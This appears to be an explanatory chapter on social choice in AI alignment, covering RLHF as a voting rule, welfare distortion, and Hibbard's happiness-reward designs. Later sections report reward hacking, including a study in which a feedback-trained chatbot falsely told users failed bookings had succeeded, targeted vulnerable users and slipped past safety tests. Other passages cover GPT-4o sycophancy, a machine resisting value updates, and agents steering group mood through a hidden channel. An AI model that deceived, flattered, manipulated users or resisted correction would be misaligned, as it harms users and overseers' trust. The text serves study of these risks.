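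Like the least misery rule, a group average can reveal one person's mood. If Ana knows that her mood score is 8 and a screen shows that she and Ben average 5, she can work out that Ben's is 2.

Whether the loss of individual information is acceptable depends on the decision. Someone who trains teachers can learn from the atmosphere of a whole class without knowing which pupil was unhappy, but a system meant to notice pupils in difficulty can't rely on a group label. Giving pupils a private way to ask for help would reveal less about everyone else than individual emotion recognition, though it would miss those who don't ask.

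### A proposal to steer group emotion

Koch, Nahulan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Intelligence Systems in the Flow of Group Emotions*, propose using conversational agents to change a group's mood. Each agent would classify its own user's mood from that person's messages. The agents would share summaries of these classifications, and software would group similar moods and identify the most common one. The agents would then coordinate their replies, using encouragement, sympathy or humour to spread positive feelings and stop negative ones from spreading. The system would adjust the timing and style of the messages according to how people's emotions changed.

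The abstract mentions experimental results, but the paper contains no test data to support its statement that the framework "proves effective". It presents an architecture, several ways to connect agents and users, and three imagined uses (customer service, a mental health platform and online medical consultations). It also describes an IBM patent application that was still pending when the paper appeared.

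The paper cites evidence that emotions can spread online. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts, and those users then wrote slightly more negative posts. The changes amounted to at most about 0.1% of the words people used, and words are an imperfect measure of feelings. The experiment makes it plausible that messages can influence a group's mood, but doesn't show that coordinated agents could do so reliably or that people would be better off.

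Koch and colleagues want the agents to direct their replies at users whose emotions differ from the group's, to make the group's emotions more alike. In some designs, the agents would coordinate through a hidden channel. Directing replies this way might help if one person's bad temper is spoiling a discussion for everyone. But in the group at 10, 10, 0 and 0, the two unhappy people may be upset because the other two have just agreed on a plan that harms them. Cheering up the unhappy pair would make the group's mood more uniform without changing the plan.

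## Welfare inferred from choices between AI answers

Developers of chatbots usually ask people for their judgement instead of reading their faces. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use many such choices to decide how the chatbot will answer everyone. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People called raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair.
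2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. They train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The second step normally uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{a rater picks A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

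Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If there are only two answers and 60% of raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41.

That gap would fit a single person who slightly prefers A and often wavers. But the same split could come from a hundred people who never waver, sixty of whom want A and forty B. The formula treats their disagreement as noise. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person the scores describe a "mythical user". The chatbot then learns to satisfy this user, so fitting the scores settles a conflict between real people by a definite aggregation rule, even if the developers thought they were only estimating quality.

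### The voting rule inside the reward model

The rule is close to the Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen rival. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace parts of this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on chess tournaments.

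At the best fit, an answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all its rivals, must equal its actual win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. This predicted average rises with the score along the same curve for every answer, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

The equivalence requires that raters supply unlimited comparisons, that the two answers in each comparison be drawn independently from the same pool, and that the reward model be able to score each answer independently of the others. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Many developers also collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is a different voting rule called Copeland's rule.

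Even under ideal conditions, the result depends on which answers are in the pool. Suppose raters always pick the answer they prefer, and 60% prefer A to B, so A wins. Now add a paraphrase of B that everyone finds very slightly worse than B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against the paraphrase, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score. This violates Arrow's independence condition. Language models often produce paraphrases, so the problem is realistic. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many similar answers in the pool, though someone must decide how to measure similarity.

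Real reward models don't meet the last ideal condition. Each is one function that scores all answers from their features, so changing one answer's score changes others. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a model can therefore score one answer below another even when every voter prefers the first, which violates the Pareto condition.

In a small example based on *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), each answer has two features, and a single rater values an answer at half the first feature plus all of the second.

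| Answer | Features | Rater's value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The reward model also adds up weighted features, but the squares of its two weights must sum to 1. It fits the data best with nearly all its weight on the first feature, because *a* then scores far above both *b* and *c*. The model therefore ranks *b* above *c*, although the only rater prefers *c*. With several raters, no explicit limit on the weights is needed, because large weights fit badly wherever raters disagree.

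In Hollender and Kraiczy's paper, the voters are principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people. A few principles will agree about a pair of answers much more often than a large crowd will, so the failure matters more for them. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models don't necessarily prevent it. It can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two. For models that add up weighted features, they prove that the Pareto condition holds in an idealised case where the comparisons point evenly in all directions and the paired answers are equally far apart. The proofs show that the failure can occur, but not how often it does in practice. They suggest that developers should choose carefully which pairs to show raters, as well as which raters to hire.

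### Sixty people against forty

A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers, but not how much better it is. The totals can still contain some of that information if people choose less consistently when they care less. The table uses each person's gain in place of the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Population | A's share if everyone picks what they prefer | A's share under Bradley-Terry | Total gains from A and from B |
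|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gain 1 from A, 40 gain 5 from B | 60% | 44% | 60 and 200 |
| 80 gain 1 from A, 20 gain 50 from B | 80% | 58% | 80 and 1,000 |
| 100 gain 0.34 from A | 100% | 58% | 34 and 0 |

In the first population, B wins under Bradley-Terry because the sixty people with little at stake pick A only 73% of the time, while the other forty almost always pick B. This agrees with the total. In the second population, A wins although the total strongly favours B. Someone who gains 5 from B already picks it 99.3% of the time, so raising the gain to 50 hardly changes how often they pick it. If more than about 68% of people gain 1 from A, A wins however much the rest would lose.

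A gets the same share of choices in the third population as in the second, so a reward model would give the two answers the same scores in both cases, even though A is slightly better for everyone in one and disastrous for a fifth of the people in the other. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the size of the gain, no method can reliably tell from such shares which option has the higher total welfare, even when there are only two.

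Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that asks students whether they want its college-admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the company's customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This saves the majority a little time but may leave poorer students unable to afford college.

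Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, comparisons rank answers by average welfare if people's departures from the average are random, independent from answer to answer, and equally spread for all answers. The Pell Grant example does not meet these requirements because the disagreement is concentrated on one topic.

The table also implicitly compares people, because it is based on the assumption that a gain of 1 makes everyone's choices equally consistent. If Dev cares as much as Ana but clicks at random half the time, his choices shift the totals half as far as hers. The reward model then underestimates his stake, much as a camera would if his face showed only half of what he felt. If all raters became more careful, A's share in the first population would move back towards 60%, and if they were perfectly careful, their choices would give no information about who cares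 more.

Damping strong preferences has an advantage too, because a rule that caps each person's influence offers some protection against a utility monster. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a cap doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Under the Borda count, a rater whose favourite answer has one serious rival can help the favourite by ranking that rival below answers the rater actually thinks are worse.

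Halpern and colleagues report that a single comparison from each person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, so it can't support rules that favour equality. With two comparisons per person, and some assumptions about how preferences are structured, researchers can work out which types of people the population contains and apply any rule they like. Response times may also help, for the same reason they help with happiness surveys.

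Another remedy is to show the disagreement by giving each answer a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to do this, using comparisons in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The training data did not label which standard applied. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. A model with ranges did so 13.4% of the time when it scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, with only slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%). The same model preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time when it used the average, so the improvement came from the cautious rule, a relative of maximin that penalises an answer if it does badly by either standard.

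The final step of training can magnify the reward model's errors. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives answer $y$ with a probability proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$, where $p_0(y)$ is the probability before training and $t$ is the strength of the training. Suppose the chatbot gave A and B equally often before training. In the second population, A scores 0.34 higher than B, so a strength of 1 makes the chatbot give A 58% of the time, which matches the share of raters who chose A. A strength of 10 raises this to 97%, and the twenty people who badly need B almost never get it.

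### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss of welfare with a quantity called distortion. They take the highest average utility that a chatbot could achieve if its developers knew everyone's utilities, and divide it by the average it achieves after training on comparisons. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. If it is 2, the method delivers only half of the achievable welfare in the worst case.

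They put each person's utility for each answer between 0 and 1, and assume that a rater picks A over B with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(u_A - u_B)})$. The number $\beta$ says how consistently people choose. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. For large $\beta$ this is roughly $\beta/2$.

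| $\beta$ | How often a rater picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of achievable welfare this guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The proof constructs a population that splits 50-50 on every pair of answers. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and about 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from a special answer and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The small group's strong preference for the special answer exactly offsets everyone else's weak preference against it. The special answer has 2.53 times the average utility of any other, but no one could identify it from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

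Training methods differ in how close they come to this limit:

- Nash learning from human feedback reaches it, with or without the penalty for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour.
- RLHF without the penalty has a distortion of at most the square of the limit (6.4 when $\beta$ is 5), and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, twice the limit.
- RLHF with the penalty has a distortion that can grow exponentially with $\beta$. If the two answers in a comparison don't come independently from one pool, there is no upper limit at all.

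Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

The penalty makes RLHF worse because the chatbot may have to choose between answers that raters seldom compared. Suppose again that $\beta = 5$, and that there are three answers. For 97% of people, *a* is worth 0.2, *b* nothing and *c* 1. For the other 3%, *b* is worth 1 and the others nothing. Suppose also that *c* is in nearly every comparison, but the chatbot hardly ever gave *c* before training and the penalty keeps it that way. Both *a* and *b* nearly always lose to *c*, but *b* wins slightly more often (3.6% against 3.2%) because the 3% strongly prefer it. So *b* gets the higher score and the chatbot learns to give it, for an average utility of 0.03. Answer *a* would have given 0.19, and 71% of raters would have picked it over *b* in a direct comparison.

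Nash learning avoids this mistake by using the results of direct contests. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat on average. In this example it would choose *a*. In the holiday example, where majorities among Ana, Ben and Chloe form a cycle, it would pick each destination a third of the time.

The bounds are a good reason to take Nash learning seriously, but they describe the worst populations that Gölz and colleagues could construct, and ordinary populations may lose far less welfare. The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities in the 2.5% example would leave every choice unchanged but shrink the ratio from 2.53 to about 1.01. A distortion of 2.53 therefore means little unless a utility of 0 has a definite meaning, such as an answer of no use to the person.

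### Guarantees for groups and individuals

A group can also do badly even when average welfare is high. A chatbot that knows something about its users can give different users different answers. Suppose there are two possible answers, and half the users get a welfare of 1 from the first and 0 from the second, while the other half get the reverse. Choosing between the answers with the same probabilities for every user gives an average welfare of ½, while giving each user the answer that suits them gives 1.

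*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible distortion bound to every group on a list at once. This is difficult because groups overlap. A user may be elderly, a beginner and a nurse, and the best answers for those three groups may differ. Training separately for each combination could take up to $2^K$ models for $K$ groups. The paper's method trains one model, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of $K$, though it also rises as the smallest group gets smaller. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the chatbot is allowed to give, that group's distortion approaches 1.

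A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure welfare. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which means it got about 93% of the welfare achievable with a single mixture for the group, instead of 78%. The test gives little evidence of how real raters would choose between long answers, and the guarantee covers only groups that someone has listed.

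When one model must serve everyone, developers can instead limit how badly anyone fares. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that this can be a fairly simple calculation if each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A model's effect on people is then described by a list of numbers, called its impact, that gives how much of each feature the model delivers compared with choosing between answers at random.

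Suppose a model's impact is +0.3 on detail and −0.1 on warmth. Ana's weights for these features are 2 and 1, so her welfare is $2(0.3) + 1(-0.1) = 0.5$. Dev's weights are −1 and 2, so his welfare is −0.5, and he would do better with random answers. Total welfare is also a weighted sum of the impact's entries. The set of achievable impacts is convex, meaning that any blend of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Maximising a weighted sum over such a set is a standard problem that computers solve well. Requiring Dev's welfare to be at least 0 adds one more linear condition, and the solution is the same as if his welfare had extra weight in the total.

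Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to people's choices in four domains: kidney allocation, food donations, the trolley problems of the Moral Machine project, and chatbot answers. One rule they examined, random dictatorship, settles each question the way a randomly drawn person would. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, because a person's report counts only when that person is drawn. Random dictatorship lost 15.7% of the achievable welfare for kidneys, 26.0% for chatbot answers, 31.0% for food and 41.8% for trolley problems.

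These losses are also relevant to ordinary training, because in this framework RLHF has the same average effect as copying a random rater on each question, provided that people ask the same kinds of questions in training and in use. If raters also always pick what they prefer and label equally often, RLHF is equivalent to random dictatorship. This differs from the Borda result because the model here keeps giving both answers, in proportions that reflect the raters' choices. A chatbot trained hard enough to give only the top-scoring answer would in effect choose the Borda winner, and raters could again gain by lying about their preferences.

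They report the effects of limits on harm mainly for the chatbot data, which covers 2,387 people. Without limits, some people did worse than they would have with random answers, whether the model maximised total welfare, used RLHF or copied random people. With limits, nobody's welfare fell below the chosen floor. Average welfare fell as the floor rose, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences lowered welfare for others. The same calculation can set a floor for a group's combined welfare, but one member could still do very badly when the group meets it.

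These results are calculated from fitted preferences, and no one trained a new chatbot to check them. For the chatbot data, the features were a 15-number summary of each answer, so anything the summary leaves out can't affect anyone's estimated welfare. Replacing the weighted sums with curved utilities changed the results little, and acting on the simpler model lost at most 4% of welfare in any domain. A more basic concern is that the size of each person's weights depends on how consistently they chose, so a careless rater counts for less in the total. A floor of 0 is safer here, because halving all of Dev's weights doesn't change whether he is above or below it.

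### Whether preferences are the right target

These methods all try to satisfy preferences more fairly or more fully, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. People often construct a preference on the spot from reasons and values, and it can change with the context. Some values may also have no common measure. Someone asked to choose between a frank answer and a gentle one about her father's illness may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. If forced to pick, she may do so at random, and the reward model will score the two answers as equal.

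Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that combined preferences may not reflect welfare, and that training often treats a judgement about one standard as an overall judgement. In the data on helpfulness and harmlessness, for example, a rater who picks the more harmless reply has followed an instruction, and hasn't said which reply would make her own life go better. They propose that developers align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

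This is a strong objection to treating reward scores as measurements of welfare, but it works less well as a way to avoid aggregation, because people also disagree about what a good assistant would do. Halpern and colleagues point out that writing a set of principles also involves combining preferences. Still, people may agree more easily on standards than on answers. Two people with opposite politics can both want a chatbot to report election results accurately. Where people can't agree, different systems can follow different standards.

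Even if preferences are a flawed target, what people say they prefer is still better evidence of their welfare than their facial expressions. One person's face is a weak guide to feelings, and even an accurate reading would cover only a moment. A person comparing two answers can consider what happens later. Suppose one chatbot tells a woman that her mole needs a biopsy and another tells her not to worry. The first answer will make her look more frightened, but if she knows the facts, she can still choose it and explain why.

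A user who doesn't know the facts may prefer the comforting answer, which is one way that chatbots learn to please people instead of helping them. Asking people which answer is better also has less of an advantage when the person who answers isn't the person affected. A paid rater who decides which reply would be better for a stranger is guessing at the stranger's welfare, just like annotators who label strangers' faces.

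## What happens once a system acts on the signal

Acting on a group signal adds a source of error beyond the sensors, raters and formulas already described, because an action can change the signal without making anyone better off. A chatbot can get more positive reactions by flattering its users, whereas a heater can hardly make people look comfortable without making them comfortable. People can also change the reactions they show if they know that a system is monitoring them.

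### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard (2001) argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* that written laws could not control a machine much more intelligent than people, because laws are ambiguous and the machine could find loopholes. He proposed instead to control what the machine learns from. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition permanently into a far more intelligent machine as its source of reward, so that people's happiness would reinforce its behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and these predictions would count as rewards too.

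Hibbard saw from the start that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. Under option A in the four-person example, Dev's death would raise the average from 7.25 to 9.33. Maximin has the same fault if it ignores the dead, since his death would also raise the lowest number from 1 to 9. Hibbard's model was a mother who values each of her children and helps whoever needs it most, but he only turned this into a formula later.

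Hibbard added in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* that relatively simple machines should have little difficulty learning to recognise happiness. The evidence on facial expressions makes this look optimistic. The dispute that followed was more about what a very powerful machine would do with any fixed definition of happiness than about what today's cameras can recognise.

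### Tiny smiling faces

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a machine with Hibbard's reward might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. A detector that learns from photographs of smiles may give a high score to anything that looks enough like a smile, and tiny pictures would produce high scores with far fewer resources than happy people would.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a possibly untrue story about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks. The network sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly but failed in the Army's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

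In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) replied that he had never proposed the Army's kind of network. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligent machine could build a detector that recognised expressions better than people do, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. He also said he had replaced the 2001 design. In the 2004 version, the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like, and the people it currently recognised as human would reinforce this learning by agreeing with its judgements.

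Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the problem affects learning from labelled examples in general. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smiling faces, so nobody gets the chance to label them as mistakes. Once it is powerful enough to make them, the reward from a vast number of tiny faces outweighs any human frowns. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version.

Hibbard was right that a superintelligent machine could tell a picture from a person, but this helps only if the machine's reward depends on the difference. In the 2001 design, engineers finalize the detector before they build the more intelligent machine. That machine could know that a molecular picture is not a happy person and still receive a reward for making the picture. A detector that improved along with the machine would be safer, and the 2004 version was a step in that direction. But that version made people's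 agreement part of the reward, so the machine could also increase its reward by getting people to agree.

Even perfect recognition of smiles would not be enough, because a machine could alter people's faces to give everyone a permanent smile, as Yudkowsky has also argued.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a related error. He had by then changed the machine's goal from visible happiness to people's "long-term life satisfaction". The true error, he wrote, was that the machine could increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He still thought the argument about smiling faces was mistaken, but called it moot.

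Better measurement cannot correct this error. Suppose a machine measures people's satisfaction perfectly and can either improve a labourer's working conditions or give him a drug that makes him content with his current ones. If the drug is cheaper and raises his satisfaction at least as much, the machine will choose the drug. Its measurement afterwards will be accurate, because the labourer really is satisfied.

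### Letting present people judge the future

Let $u_d^{t}(x)$ be the rating from 0 to 1 that person $d$, with the values she has at time $t$, gives to an outcome $x$. A machine that maximises $u_d^{\text{later}}(x)$ can gain by changing her values. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard proposed a machine that maximises $u_d^{\text{now}}(x)$ instead, and he developed the proposal further in his 2015 book.

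| Action | Ana's rating with her later values | Ana's rating with her present values |
|---|---|---|
| Make her job more interesting | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Give her a drug that makes any job delightful | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The original design chooses the drug, and the repaired one makes her job more interesting.

The present Ana cannot inspect every possible future, so Hibbard would use a simulation of her. His design has two stages:

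1. One system observes people and builds a model of the world, including a model of each person. It cannot act, so many separate systems, each assigned to one person, hold the conversations from which it learns.
2. A second system uses the model to predict the results of its possible actions. It lets the simulated present Ana explore each future, with pictures and sound, and asks her for a rating.

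The second system then combines everyone's ratings with Hibbard's averaging formula, which gives more weight to gains by the worse off. It counts only the ratings of people alive when it starts, so it cannot gain by creating new people who are easy to please.

People who die stay in the calculation with a rating of 0. If Dev dies under option A, the average falls from 7.25 to 7 instead of rising to 9.33. This removes the reward for killing unhappy people, but it doesn't protect someone whose simulation already rates his life at 0. It also causes trouble for maximin, as Hibbard points out, because once anyone has died, the lowest rating stays at 0 whatever the machine does for the living.

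The design depends on very accurate simulations, and Hibbard accepts that no computer could carry out his equations exactly. The simulated people also explore only a short period of each future. He acknowledges that judging a life by looking at it is less accurate than living it, though he expects people to recognise a catastrophe when they see one. That seems reasonable for obvious catastrophes, but a machine that searched for high ratings could select futures that look good on a short visit.

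A harder problem is that people's values also change for good reasons. Hibbard asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today. He expects people to become better educated and more intelligent, and thinks it would be catastrophic if machines kept serving people's old values. His machine would therefore relearn everyone's values regularly, perhaps at every step.

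These updates can conflict with the machine's current goal. If it is maximising today's ratings, it has a reason to prevent an update that would make it pursue something else tomorrow. Hibbard therefore makes updating part of the machine's fixed procedure, not an action it chooses. He recognises that a machine might still calculate that it should remove the procedure, and he proposes further design changes to prevent this.

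The updates also incorporate whatever values people have by then, whether they came from education or propaganda. People's present values give some protection, because most people would give a low rating to a future in which propaganda had changed their minds. But they might give an equally low rating to a change they would later welcome. A father who disapproves of his daughter's marriage may dislike a future in which he has come to approve, even if he would get there by spending time with her husband. To tell these cases apart, the machine would need a standard for which changes in values are acceptable, such as whether people had true information and were free to refuse. Hibbard's formulas specify whose values count at each moment, but include no such standard.

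### Learning from facial reactions

Real systems have used people's reactions as rewards, but they had much less power to influence people than Hibbard's machine would have. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses.

In a pilot study with 7 people and 30 sketches, ratings correlated positively with expressions of contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (frowning; −0.58) and sadness (−0.41). The researchers then recorded the faces of 28 people as they viewed 334 sketches, and measured each expression against the person's own average. They trained one network to predict reactions from the numbers that Sketch RNN uses to produce a drawing, and another to adjust those numbers to improve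 the predicted reaction.

In a double-blind comparison, 79 participants preferred the adjusted version's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. In a separate test with 76 people, all four expressions changed in the intended direction, but only the changes in amusement and sadness were statistically significant.

Smiles were still sometimes misleading. People smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own faces on the screen, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. People also showed more sadness and less concentration as they saw more sketches during a session. The network appears to have learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces, among other changes.

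Jaques and colleagues suggested that an AI system motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. Their experiment shows only that noisy facial reactions can improve drawings, a result they checked by asking people directly. Because their network could change the drawings but not the viewers, the experiment could not reproduce the error Hibbard had admitted six years earlier, in which the system changes the people themselves.

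### Reactions from millions of users

In 2017, Facebook began to count each emoji reaction, such as "love", "sad" or "angry", as five likes when it ranked posts, according to internal documents that *The Washington Post* described in October 2021. Under those weights, a post with 30 angry reactions earned 150 points and one with 100 likes earned 100.

The weights favored posts that drew strong reactions, whether pleasant or unpleasant. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. The company cut the weight of "angry" to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

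A post that angers its reader does not always leave them worse off, since they may be angry about a real injustice and glad to know about it. Giving angry reactions a weight of zero ignores this kind of anger too, so the change was a practical correction but did not make emoji reactions a measure of welfare.

OpenAI had a similar problem with user approval. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this change, combined with others, had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

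OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for flattery, and it released the model. This is the company's own account, and it does not isolate how much the user ratings contributed. It does show that people can rate a model well even when it is bad enough to withdraw.

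### A chatbot that singled out vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers repeatedly train a chatbot on user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models supplied most of the ratings. The researchers then trained the model to produce more responses like those rated highly and fewer like those rated poorly.

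At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers in some way. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In other tasks, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with users' political views however extreme they were. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

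Because not all real users are so easy to exploit, the researchers ran a version of the therapy task in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and behaved badly only with them. In the main version, the background made them easier to identify by implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held without this hint.

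Standard tests of flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so it could make a harmful model look safer.

Another remedy was to use a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to the subtler method of discouraging people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

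The main limitation is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic, especially in a task where users had a good experience after taking harmful advice. The experiment therefore cannot measure how often real training produces such behaviour, but it does show that the behaviour can arise from only a small group whose ratings reward it and some clue to who they are. Using paid raters is a little safer, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the rater and cannot adapt to one person's weaknesses.

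Later work has tested real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again. This is direct evidence that people can give high ratings to advice that makes them less inclined to treat others well, though the experiments measured intentions and did not follow the relationships.

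In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as enthusiastic support for a delusion of persecution. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential for distortion. The researchers judged this potential from the text and usually could not see what happened to the person afterwards. The pattern still suggests that Williams and colleagues' simulated users behaved somewhat like real ones.

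### How a good average hides the harm

Suppose a company updates a chatbot with 100 users, two of whom are vulnerable. The update gives the other 98 slightly better answers and encourages the two in something that ruins their lives. The two like the encouragement, so their approval rises.

| | 98 users | 2 vulnerable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare before | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Welfare after | 7.2 | 1 | 7.08 |
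| Thumbs-up rate before | 70% | 20% | 69.0% |
| Thumbs-up rate after | 71% | 95% | 71.5% |

Average welfare rises even though two people fall from 7 to 1, because 98 small gains outweigh their losses. Maximin applied to the true numbers would rule out the update, as would many rules that give priority to the worse off.

But the company has only the ratings. The two vulnerable users account for about 60% of the increase in approval, so the people the update harms appear to benefit from it most. A different aggregation rule wouldn't help. Maximin applied to approval also favours the update, because the lowest rate rises from 20% to 71%. Everyone's approval has gone up, so any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition must rank the update higher.

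Reading a sample of conversations might not reveal the harm either. If 2% of a large population of users are vulnerable, a tester who picks 50 users at random has a 36% chance of picking no vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting suspicious answers from the conversations used in training, where the harmful behaviour is most likely to appear. A company could also ask users weeks later how the system's advice worked out, since someone who enjoyed a bad answer may have changed their mind by then.

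### When exaggeration pays

People can also influence the system deliberately. In an earlier example, the sum switched from option A to option B if a camera's estimates were more than double Dev's true values. There, the inflated estimates were a measurement error, but Dev could produce them on purpose by exaggerating his reactions, and he would gain three points of welfare.

Ana could exaggerate too. If Dev triples his display, B wins, but A wins again if Ana multiplies hers by more than 2.5. Dev can then exaggerate further. After a few rounds, the readings would reflect who is the better actor more than who has more at stake.

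Some rules reward exaggeration more than others. Maximin gives everyone a reason to look more miserable than everyone else. A weighted average that gives extra weight to extreme scores is also easier to shift than a median. In one scenario in the Seoul heating study, the coldest participant's score was −1.88, the weighted average was −1.19 and the median was −0.60. If the system had used people's own reports and she had claimed −3, the weighted average would have fallen to −2.32 and the median would not have changed. The real system inferred how cold people were partly from their clothes, so participants could have influenced it by wearing less.

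Some facial reactions are harder to control than answers to a questionnaire, which is an argument for emotion recognition, but people already pose for photographs and can learn what a camera responds to. A signal that people could not control at all would prevent exaggeration, but it would also stop them from hiding their feelings or correcting a misreading.

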